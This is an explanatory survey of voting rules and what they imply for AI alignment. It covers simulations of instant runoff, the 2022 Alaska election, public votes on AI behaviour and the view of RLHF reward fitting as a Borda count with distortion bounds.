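For each state, McCune and colleagues placed 100,001 simulated voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 according to how liberal or conservative the respondents said they were. To make a more polarised version, they moved many "middle of the road" respondents towards the side of the party they identified with. They then drew three or four voters as candidates and repeated the draw 100,000 times.

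In the basic model, voters rank all the candidates from nearest to farthest. In one variation, they leave out candidates who are too far away, which means a distance of more than 0.26 when there are four candidates. In another, they shorten their ballots at random. In the most realistic model, voters leave out distant candidates, are uncertain about where candidates stand, and abstain if no candidate is nearby.

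The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter over all states, for four candidates and polarised electorates:

| Rule | Full ballots | Distant candidates left out | Ballots shortened at random | Most realistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet rule | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.173 |
| Bucklin voting | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.110 | 0.163 |
| Borda count | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.166 |
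| Instant runoff | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.152 | 0.183 |
| Plurality | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.203 |

When voters rank every candidate, the instant-runoff winner is on average 41% farther from the median voter than the Condorcet rule's winner. Uncertainty alone changes this difference very little, but it falls to 3% when voters leave out distant candidates and is 6% in the most realistic model.

Instant runoff's advantage over plurality also shrinks. With full ballots, its winners are 28% closer to the median than plurality's, but in the most realistic model they are only 10% closer. In the less polarised electorates, the advantage falls from 28% to 18%. Instant runoff still elects more moderate winners than plurality on average in these simulations, but assuming full ballots exaggerates the benefit.

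Distance from the median is an imperfect proxy for utility. On a line, an option's average distance to voters is lowest at the median and never falls as the option moves away from it. But in a polarised electorate, this average may hardly rise until the option reaches one of the camps. The 41% gap between instant runoff and the Condorcet rule could therefore correspond to a much smaller gap in average utility.

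The result also depends on why voters leave candidates unranked, which McCune and colleagues say nobody has studied thoroughly. A voter on the far left might rank a moderate whose views are far from their own to keep a conservative from winning. A different voting rule could also change behaviour. Under a Condorcet rule, candidates would have a reason to ask supporters to rank nobody else, to deny a popular centrist second-place rankings.

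### The 2022 special election in Alaska

Alaska used instant runoff in 2022 to fill a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. From left to right, the three candidates were Mary Peltola, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-choice votes, so he was eliminated first. Peltola then defeated Palin. She had also led on first-choice votes, so plurality would have elected her from the same ballots.

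The ballots show that this was a center squeeze. McCune and colleagues calculate that only about 8,500 more Palin supporters would have had to name her alone for Peltola to be the Condorcet winner. Palin asked her supporters to do this, and 36% did, so their ballots don't show whether they preferred Begich or Peltola.

Even complete rankings would not show whether electing Begich would have given voters more utility. The majority might have gained little from his victory while the minority lost a lot, as in the 51-to-49 vote between X and Y.

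If distance really measures how bad a candidate is for a voter, the ballots limit how much worse either candidate could be. The average distance to Begich could be at most three times the average distance to Peltola, because a majority of those who expressed a preference between the two chose Begich. If, for illustration, 48% preferred Peltola, the formula 2/f − 1 means the average distance to Peltola could be at most about 3.2 times the average distance to Begich. The rankings are therefore compatible with either candidate being roughly three times as far from voters, on average, as the other. To find out which was better, researchers would have had to ask voters how much the result mattered to them.

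## Public votes on how AI should behave, 2018 to 2026

The ballots in Alaska could not record how much the result mattered to each voter. Organisers of votes on AI behaviour write their own ballots, so they could ask voters this. They have mostly asked people to compare, rank or approve options, and have reported agreement or common ground rather than average utility.

### Virtual democracy

Some decisions come too often or too quickly for people to vote on each one. In virtual democracy, people vote on a sample of cases, and a model learns each person's preferences from those votes and predicts how everyone would vote on each new case.

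Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Their voters were 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website that shows people pairs of possible accidents and asks which is preferable. The car might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, for example, or swerve and kill an athlete crossing the road with his dog. The visitors made 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 each. The system has four steps:

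1. Collect the comparisons.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences. The model describes an accident by features such as the number, age and species of the victims, and gives it a utility based on those features plus a random error.
3. Combine the individual models into one summary model.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to predict what share of people would rank the possible accidents in each order, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

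Noothigattu and colleagues proved that almost any voting rule, including plurality, Borda and Copeland, will choose the accident with the highest utility in the summary model when used for the last step. If accident *a* has a higher utility than accident *b*, the model predicts that any ranking with *a* above *b* will be at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule therefore won't favour *b* over *a* if it treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up a ballot. Instant runoff can break the last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it would still choose the same accident because that accident has the most first places in every round.

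The voting rules agree because the summary model treats all voters as random variations on one common set of utilities, not because the public agrees. In such an electorate, the option with the most first places also wins every head-to-head vote. The ballots about the political assistant don't fit this pattern, because Decline has the most first places but loses both of its head-to-head votes. A summary model of those ballots would hide this conflict and the disagreement between the rules.

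The utilities in these models don't measure how much people have at stake either, because they come from how often people choose one option over another. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar criticism of a parallel project by Freedman and co-authors, which asked 289 Mechanical Turk workers to compare eight types of kidney patient and used their answers to set weights for breaking ties between equally large sets of transplants. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't make the young patient's transplant nine times as valuable.

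#### When the predicted votes are wrong

Min Kyung Lee and co-authors built WeBuildAI, a system that used virtual democracy to allocate food donations. Its voters were people involved in a food-rescue charity, including donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations. They compared pairs of possible recipients, and the system used models of their preferences to rank the recipients for each new donation. It then used the Borda count to combine these rankings, so the result did not depend directly on how much anyone had at stake.

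Predicted votes contain errors, and some voting rules are more sensitive to them than others. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) used the example of food donations to look for rules that would probably make the same choice from predicted votes as from people's true preferences. They proved that Borda is robust in this sense but that pairwise-majority consistent rules, such as Copeland, are not. These rules follow the head-to-head results whenever those results form a consistent order.

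For example, suppose 51 of 100 people rank X immediately above Y, and the other 49 rank Y first and X last among five options. A model is more likely to misorder two options that are close together in a person's ranking. If it orders X and Y correctly for 60% of the first group and 95% of the second, it predicts about 33 votes for X and 67 for Y, so Y wins the predicted head-to-head vote even though X wins the true one. Borda favours Y with or without the errors, because the 49 people put three other options between Y and X.

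Robustness of this kind doesn't guarantee low regret. A rule that ignored the votes and sent every donation to the same charity would be perfectly robust. In the example, the errors might even improve the choice, since the 49 people who rank Y far above X may have more at stake. Noise can change the winner and still leave voters closer to it, which helps reconcile this result with Goyal and Sarmasarkar's finding, described in the last section, that noise lowers Copeland's worst-case distortion.

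Conitzer and colleagues describe how virtual democracy could work in a chat assistant. For each prompt, the system would generate many candidate answers, simulate how a representative group of people would rate them, and return the answer that wins the simulated vote. The voting rule and any errors in the simulated ratings would then affect every reply.

### Votes on principles and group statements

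In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a list of principles and trained a model to follow it.

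*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* explains that Polis groups users into clusters and looks for statements with high approval in every cluster, rather than simply adding up the agreement. Suppose the three groups in the political assistant example are the clusters, and people agree with any option worth at least 0.5 to them. Everyone then agrees with Both sides, while each of the other options has no support in at least one cluster.

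But if the groups of 40 and 35 people value "Both sides" at only 0.1, every option has a cluster in which nobody agrees with it, so this test cannot distinguish between the options, even though "Take a position" has the highest average utility. An "agree" vote is also recorded the same way whether the voter values the option at 0.5 or 1. Anthropic's tests of the finished model measured its abilities and social biases, not how much the participants gained or lost from its answers.

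The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and co-authors presented in *Science* in 2024, was built for political discussion rather than for setting AI behaviour. It is relevant here because people use it to choose between texts written by a language model. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* describes two rounds of voting:

1. The members of a group write down their opinions. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system keeps the winner.
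2. After the system has produced four winners in this way, the members rank those four themselves. The winner becomes the group's statement.

The first round is virtual democracy and the second is an ordinary vote. Both use the Schulze rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, the rule compares chains of head-to-head wins, where a chain is as strong as its narrowest win. Option A ranks above option B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

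The example of 23 voters in the first section shows how this works. They preferred A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10 and C to A by 15 to 8. A's chain to B is its direct win, with a strength of 12. B's chain to A goes through C and has a strength of 13, the smaller of 13 and 15, so B ranks above A. B's direct win over C also has a strength of 13, while C's chain to B, through A, has a strength of 12. B therefore ranks above C too, and wins.

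Tessler and co-authors found that the views of people who used the machine converged. This does not show that average utility rose, because a group can converge on a position that is worse for its members.

### OpenAI's public rankings

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave their views on matters the Model Spec covers. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. All participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

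OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with those of a reasoning model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI did not use a voting rule to turn the participants' rankings into a decision.

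OpenAI then used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. In one method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In the other, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. The public vote was advisory, since company reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

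The 80% figure is weak evidence about utility because it gives a choice between two almost equally good answers the same weight as a choice between a helpful answer and a harmful one. OpenAI notes that the reasoning model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. This may have made the Spec look closer to public opinion than its text is.

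#### Ratings of what a good answer should do

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) analysed a second task done by the same participants. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. A positive rating meant that the answer should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should not, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

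One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. On average, participants rated leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it positively, but they also rated including relevant Islamic context positively. Some averages in the dataset are one person's opinion, because criteria added by a participant were rated only by that participant.

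To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable score. The weight of a criterion is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 has the same weight. Adding up the ratings would give the first criterion 80 and the second 10. The formula therefore differs from a utilitarian sum, in which 16 people count for 16 times as much as one.

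Hitzig and colleagues checked these scores in a second study. Its 982 participants, 685 of whom had taken part before, ranked three answers to each of 140 prompts. The researchers combined the rankings by averaging each answer's position, which gives the same order as the Borda count.

The scores put about 75% of pairs of answers in the same order as this combined ranking. They predicted individual participants' choices only a little over 60% of the time, partly because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people.

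These ratings come closer to measuring utility than rankings do, because they record how much people care. But people rated criteria rather than whole answers, and one person's 10 may not mean the same as another's. A researcher willing to accept those problems could add up each participant's ratings of the criteria that an answer meets, treat the total as that person's utility for the answer, and calculate the regret of different voting rules.

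### Which rules find common ground

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, from March 2026, directly compares voting rules on written statements, using simulated voters. The researchers drew electorates of 100 from 815 profiles of imaginary American adults, which included details such as age, job, religion and politics. A language model, GPT-5-mini, wrote one statement for each profile, then ranked all 100 statements from each profile's point of view by repeatedly picking the top ten and bottom ten of those that remained.

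The researchers drafted 13 topics, including the role of AI in society. They used three of the most polarising and three of the least, and AI was not among them. For each topic they planned ten electorates and drew four samples from each. Each sample contained 20 voters and 20 statements, and the voting rules chose a winner from it. The researchers then judged the winner by the rankings of all 100 voters.

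When GPT-5-mini stood in for the voters and scored every statement, the resulting order often matched the order of the statements in the prompt, or its reverse. Asking it to pick the top and bottom ten instead largely avoided this. Even so, rankings produced with low and medium reasoning effort had a correlation of only 0.80, so part of each simulated voter's ranking is probably noise.

#### What critical epsilon measures

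The study judges winners by a measure called critical epsilon, which is based on the right of a group to veto statements in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the available statements to it. A group with 60% needs to agree on only 40%. Critical epsilon shows by how much the strongest objection to a statement exceeds this threshold. If a share t of the voters all prefer a share s of the statements to it, then

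critical epsilon = the largest possible value of t + s − 1, or 0 if that value is negative.

A lower critical epsilon is better, and 0 means that no group can block the statement. In the political assistant example, the 60 people who rank Decline last all prefer the other two options, which are two thirds of the list. Decline's critical epsilon is therefore 0.6 + 0.667 − 1 = 0.267.

Critical epsilon is not utility regret. It depends only on rankings, so it stays the same when people's utilities change without changing their order:

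| Option | Critical epsilon | Regret with the original utilities | Regret if 75 people value Both sides at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.267 | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| Take a position | 0.067 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Both sides | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |

In the original 51-to-49 vote between X and Y, X has a critical epsilon of 0 and a regret of 0.439.

The researchers asked simulated voters to rate statements from 0 to 10 to measure how polarising each topic was. They could have used these ratings to roughly estimate average utility, but used them only to choose the topics. They discuss welfare separately and suggest that the Borda score could serve as a proxy for welfare when several statements have a critical epsilon of 0.

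#### The order of the rules

The next table gives the average critical epsilon of the winners, in percent. "Random" means a statement drawn at random from all 100.

| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
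| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 2.33 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Random | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 | 2.68 | 1.42 | 1.28 |

The five voting rules rank in the same order on every topic. Plurality always does worse than picking a statement at random, and instant runoff does worse than random on the Electoral College and policing. On the Electoral College, 22.5% of plurality's winners had a critical epsilon below 1%, compared with 71.4% of randomly picked statements.

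Plurality probably does badly because, with 20 voters choosing among 20 statements, a statement can win with a few first-place votes even if most voters rank it near the bottom. In Smith's simulations with honest voters, Borda, Copeland, instant runoff and plurality came in a similar order, but plurality did far better than a random winner. Both results can be right, because a statement that a minority likes very much may have above-average utility even if many others would veto it.

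Veto by consumption was expected to come first, because its winner always has a critical epsilon of 0 among the sampled voters and statements. Under this rule, designed by Ianovski and Kondratev, all voters wear down their least favourite options at the same rate until one is left. For this rule, the experiment mainly tests whether a sample of 20 is large enough to represent 100. The order of the other rules is more informative, because nobody designed them to satisfy this measure. The researchers found the same order in real rankings, including votes from Polish local elections, the Eurovision Song Contest and the Habermas Machine.

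The study also proposes its own rule for cases with too many voters or statements to consider them all. Randomly chosen voters, one at a time, delete the statement they like least from a sample of statements until only one is left. The sample size needed does not depend on the size of the public. The formula in the proof requires about 10,800 statements to guarantee a critical epsilon of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, but the results with samples of 20 suggest that far fewer may be enough in practice.

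#### Statements written by a language model

A developer could ask a language model to write a compromise statement instead of choosing one by vote. When the researchers gave a GPT model 20 statements and the voters' rankings of them, its compromise usually had a lower critical epsilon than the instant-runoff winner, but veto by consumption and Borda did slightly better overall.

The compromises were much worse for some one-sided electorates. When all the voters were conservative and the topic was abortion, statements the model wrote without any information about the voters had an average critical epsilon of 27.75%, compared with 17.51% for random statements and 0.13% for those chosen by veto by consumption. Giving the model the voters' profiles lowered its figure to 10.65%. When all the voters were progressive, the figure for statements written without voter information was 1.85%, which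 suggests that what the model wrote as a middle position on abortion was much closer to the progressive side.

### Near-duplicate options

A language model can produce any number of answers that differ only in wording, whereas candidates in a political election are usually distinct. Under some voting rules, adding near-identical answers changes the result.

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice of restaurant, in which 52% of voters prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% prefer an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality. A rule is independent of clones if adding a near-copy of an option never changes the result in this way. They consider this property important for chatbots because candidate answers are often very similar.

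Under Borda, duplicates can instead help the option they resemble. Suppose somebody adds a second phrasing of "Take a position" to the political assistant's ballot, and everyone ranks it immediately below the first. The original phrasing now wins with 195 points to 190 for "Both sides", so Borda's regret rises from 0 to 0.275. The original gains 100 points because all 100 people rank it above the copy, while "Both sides" gains only 65, from the people who prefer it to the copy.

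If two copies of Decline are added instead, and every voter again ranks them just below the original, Decline wins by 280 points to 245, with a regret of 0.325. Whoever drafts the list could therefore make any of the three options win under Borda without changing any voter's opinion. In both cases, instant runoff and Schulze choose the same option as they did without the copies. Conitzer and colleagues write that Borda "badly violates" independence of clones, and note that standard training on pairwise comparisons implicitly uses Borda.

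Borda's good results in the *Common Ground* experiment may depend on where the statements came from. Each of the 100 statements represented a different simulated voter, so a popular view would tend to appear in more statements than an unusual one, and the number of near-duplicates gives some information about public opinion. If a developer instead asks one model for 100 answers, the number of near-duplicates mostly reflects which answers that model tends to produce.

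Independence of clones also has a drawback, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see no difference between the neutral ones. If 51% of voters prefer the insult, Schulze chooses it, just as it would if there were only one neutral statement. The other 49% prefer 99% of the list to the insult, so the insult's critical epsilon is 0.48. The more neutral statements there are, the worse the insult does on this measure, because their number shows how unusual the insult is among the model's answers.

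That argument works only if the model's answers are a fair sample of what people might reasonably propose. If a model wrote 99 insults and one neutral statement, the insults would get the same advantage. The formal guarantee for Schulze is also narrow, since it covers only options that every voter treats as interchangeable. Two answers that most people find equivalent can still affect the result if a few people separate them in their rankings.

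Another approach is to merge duplicates before anyone votes. For a shorter version of their dataset, Hitzig and colleagues had a language model and human reviewers combine criteria that repeated the same idea. They kept up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. The shorter list for the question about polygyny contains neither of the two conflicting criteria about religion.

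## Preference training as a Borda count, and the effect of noisy comparisons, 2023 to 2026

The people who compare answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are voting, because the training method combines their choices by a fixed rule. That rule is the Borda count if every pair of answers comes up equally often.

### How comparisons become a reward

RLHF begins with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. It then has three steps:

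1. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Many people do this for many prompts.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a number. Answers that people tend to pick get higher numbers.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, but limits how far it can drift from the reference model, the version that existed before this training.

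Without the limit on drift, training would push the model towards always giving the answer with the highest reward, so the result would depend only on which answer the reward model ranks first.

The usual way to fit the rewards comes from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with utilities u picks answer a over answer b with probability

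σ(β[u(a) − u(b)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The noise parameter β measures how closely the choices follow the utilities. Someone who values two answers equally picks each one 50% of the time. If they value one answer 0.5 more than the other, they pick it 62% of the time when β is 1 and 92% when β is 5.

The developer sees only the choices, and finds the rewards r that make them most likely, with r(a) − r(b) in place of β[u(a) − u(b)]. If one person made all the comparisons and followed the model, the rewards would approach that person's utilities multiplied by β, plus a constant. When people disagree, no single set of rewards describes them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted rewards as the utility function of a "mythical user".

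### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how this mythical user orders the options. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who pick a over b. If every pair comes up equally often, the fit chooses rewards that maximise

Σ p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over all pairs in both orders. The Borda result then follows in three steps:

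1. Raising r(a) slightly changes this total at a rate of Σ [p(a, b) − σ(r(a) − r(b))], summed over the other options b. At the maximum this rate is zero, so the number of wins the model predicts for a equals the number a actually has.
2. An option with reward t has Σ σ(t − r(b)) predicted wins, if we count half a win for the comparison with itself. The formula is the same for every option, and it rises with t.
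3. An option therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has more wins. Its total wins across all opponents are its Borda score.

In the political assistant example, with people who always pick the option they prefer, the fitted rewards are 0.61 for Both sides, 0.20 for Take a position and 0 for Decline. They imply these choices:

| Comparison | People who pick the first option | Prediction from the rewards |
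|---|---|---|
| Both sides or Take a position | 65% | 60.1% |
| Both sides or Decline | 60% | 64.9% |
| Take a position or Decline | 60% | 55.1% |

Every prediction is wrong by about five percentage points, but the errors cancel for each option. The "Both sides" option has 125 predicted wins in 200 comparisons, the same as its Borda score.

The proof describes what fitting the Bradley–Terry model does with any set of choices, whether or not people follow that model. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. In one of their examples, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American programme for students from poorer families. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention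 the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal.

If people instead rated the utility of each answer, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average utility, even without data on who gave which rating. The information needed to recover it is lost when people compare answers. But in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this research, the speaker notes that in some scenarios the fitted rewards still rank options in the same order as the underlying utilities.

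#### When some answers appear more often

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any reward to any option, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. If some options appear more often than others, the fit still counts wins but gives more weight to wins against common options.

How often each answer is drawn for comparison can change the winner for the 23 voters in the first section, whose majorities form a cycle. With equal frequencies, C has the highest reward because it wins the Borda count. If the developer instead draws C half of the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each, B's weighted win rate is 52.7% and C's is 52.2%. B then gets the highest reward, even though the voters' preferences are the same. If the language model itself generates the answers being compared, the answers it already tends to give have the most influence as opponents.

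Gölz and colleagues say that the link to Borda no longer holds if the developer doesn't draw the two answers independently, and they see no obvious way to extend it to that case. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to users' choices between two anonymous answers. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could affect the ranking.

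Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that in their setting DPO is equivalent to RLHF, so it also follows the Borda count. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes that both methods often assume that everyone who compares answers has the same preferences.

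### When the reward model overrules everyone

The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, Arrow's condition that an option everyone prefers to another must rank above it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that preference training can violate this condition when there are limits on how the reward model can assign rewards.

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it works from their features. Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They take a full ranking from each person and assume that each ranking also comes from some set of weights.

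Here is a small example with four answers and two features, caution and clarity:

| Answer | Caution | Clarity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 1.39 |

Three quarters of people want more caution and one quarter want less. Everyone also likes clarity, but cares about it much less than caution. They all prefer S to P because the two are equally cautious and S is clearer, but the fitted reward is lower for S than for P.

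The problem comes from the other comparisons. Q and R each beat P with 75% of the votes, although R is three times as cautious as Q. In a linear model, a larger difference in caution produces a larger majority unless clarity offsets it. The model can therefore fit the equal majorities only by giving clarity a negative weight, which lowers the reward of R, the clearest answer. The best fit gives caution a weight of 0.60 and clarity a weight of −0.39, which makes S look worse than P.

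The same example violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires a linear model to rank the options in the majority's order whenever some set of weights can reproduce that order. Here the majority's order is R, Q, S, P, and the cautious majority's weights reproduce it. Ge and colleagues proved that both failures can occur under a wide range of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

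How much this matters depends on the reward model. If a linear model has at least as many independent features as there are answers, it can give the answers any rewards, and the problem disappears. Large reward models use many features, but they must score answers to a vast number of prompts with the same weights. In the example, a developer who only wants the top answer loses no utility, because R still comes first. The problem would affect a choice between P and S.

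### Losses that imitate other voting rules

If the loss function determines the voting rule, as *Differential Voting* argues, a developer can change the rule while keeping the same kind of reward model.

If the developer shows each pair of options to many people and trains only on the majority's choice, an option's wins in the training data equal the number of opponents it beats by majority, which is its Copeland score. The reward model, fitted with a small penalty to keep rewards finite, then ranks options by this score.

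Ge and colleagues designed a family of losses, based on majority preferences, that satisfy pairwise majority consistency. They then proved that any method that trains a linear reward model using only the majority's choices must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, which violates Pareto optimality (PO). To satisfy both conditions, they designed a different rule, Leximax Copeland subject to PO, which adapts the Copeland rule to respect unanimous preferences.

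Other methods do not use a reward model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains the language model to win as many comparisons as possible. Gölz and colleagues note that this also maximises the Borda score if nothing limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) seeks a mixture of answers that no alternative beats in more than half of comparisons on average. Without the limit on drift, it amounts to the voting rule called maximal lotteries.

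Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the comparisons but changed what the reward model estimates. Their distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible rewards, and a wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some people picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The method detected this conflict although the data did not label it. When they penalised answers with uncertain rewards, the reward model was much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

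### How random choices reveal strength of preference

The Borda count has unlimited distortion when rankings are exact, which would be a problem for RLHF. But real comparisons contain errors, and under the Bradley–Terry model these errors give information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, because people pick the worse option less often when they have more at stake.

In the 51-to-49 vote between X and Y, the 51 people who prefer X value it only 0.1 more than Y, while the other 49 value Y at 1 and X at 0. The share of comparisons that Y wins is

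0.51 × σ(−0.1β) + 0.49 × σ(β).

| β | Lukewarm supporters of X who pick X | Share of all choices for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 62.7% |
| 20 | 88.1% | 55.1% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 49.1% |
| No errors | 100% | 49.0% |

Y, the better option, wins until β reaches about 39. Above that, the lukewarm majority is consistent enough to win with its 51 votes.

With exact ballots, no voting rule could distinguish this electorate from the one in the first section with the opposite stakes. When β is 5, Y wins 68% of the comparisons in this electorate and X wins 69% in the other, so majority rule chooses correctly in both.

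Errors also require the developer to collect more data. If β is 0.1, Y wins 51.1% of the comparisons, and the developer would need about 8,300 comparisons for Y's lead to exceed two standard errors, compared with about 31 when β is 5. The guarantees below assume an unlimited number of comparisons.

### The best guarantee any rule can give

Gölz and colleagues used this effect to calculate distortion for people who disagree and make errors. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1, which need not add up to 1, and compares options according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone.

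If the chance of picking an option rose linearly with its advantage in utility, majority rule would always choose the better of two options, because each person would influence the result in proportion to their stake, as in the weighted majority from the first section. But the logistic curve flattens out, so when β is 5, a person with a stake of 1 has only about four times the influence of a person with a stake of 0.1. The first picks their preferred option 49 percentage points more often than chance, and the second 12 points more often.

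To measure the resulting loss, Gölz and colleagues put straight lines above and below the curve. The steepest slope of the curve, per unit of utility, is β/4, and its average slope between 0 and 1 is σ(β) − ½. If U(x) and U(y) are the average utilities of two options, the share of people who pick x over y satisfies

[σ(β) − ½]·U(x) − (β/4)·U(y) ≤ p(x, y) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·U(x) − [σ(β) − ½]·U(y).

If x wins at least half of the comparisons, the right-hand side cannot be negative. U(y) is then at most D times U(x), where

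D = (β/4) / [σ(β) − ½] = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Maximal lotteries give this guarantee for any number of options. By definition, a maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with any option, including the one with the highest average utility. By the inequality, that option's average utility is therefore at most D times the lottery's.

#### Why no rule can do better

Suppose there are many options and β is 5. About 20% of people value one option, *a*, at 1 and every other option at 0. The other 80% value *a* at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The average utility of *a* is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

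With these numbers, every comparison comes out 50–50. The small group nearly always picks *a*, which offsets the large group picking its opponent 62% of the time. When *a* is not in the comparison, everyone is equally likely to pick either option. If each person makes only one comparison, the data don't distinguish *a* from the other options, so a rule can select it only by chance. The ratio of the averages is about 2.5. It approaches D, which is 2.53 for this β, as the large group's utilities get smaller and the group sizes change to keep the comparisons balanced.

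If each person makes several comparisons, a complex enough rule might identify *a* from the patterns in each person's choices. In that case, the limit holds for any rule that gives a Condorcet loser at most a 1/m chance of winning, where m is the number of options. Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries all meet this condition.

As with classical distortion, the ratio is worst when little is at stake. As it approaches D, both averages approach zero, and so does the regret. When β is 5, regret in this kind of electorate peaks at about 0.21, where the large group values the other options at about 0.35 and the ratio is only 2.04.

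### How noise reverses the classical ranking

Gölz and colleagues proved that Borda's distortion is at most D², and that for large β it can be close to β, about twice the distortion of maximal lotteries. Alipour and Goyal lowered the upper bound to 2D and proved the same bound for Copeland. In their model, each voter submits a full ranking, built from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining options with a probability that rises with its utility. The probability that a voter ranks one option above another then follows the Bradley–Terry model.

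As in metric distortion, a Copeland winner W either beats the best option or beats some option Y that beats the best option. In the first case, the ratio is at most D. In the second, if Y is at least half as good as the best option, W's victory over Y keeps the ratio below 2D. If Y is worse than that, Alipour and Goyal use the fact that W does at least as well against Y as the best option does. By straight-line bounds like those above, this is possible only if W's average utility is at least 1/(2D) of the best option's.

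When β is below about 3.8, D² is lower than 2D. Copeland also satisfies the D² limit, because each of its two victories contributes a factor of at most D. The table uses the lower of the two figures. Its values for plurality and instant runoff are for 100 options.

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | 1.08 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| Borda count | 1.12 to 1.17 | 3.48 to 5.07 | 8.03 to 10.0 |
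| Copeland rule | 1.08 to 1.17 | 2.53 to 5.07 | 5.00 to 10.0 |
| Plurality | At most 7.39 | At least 49 | At least 49 |
| Instant runoff | – | At least 17 | At least 49 |

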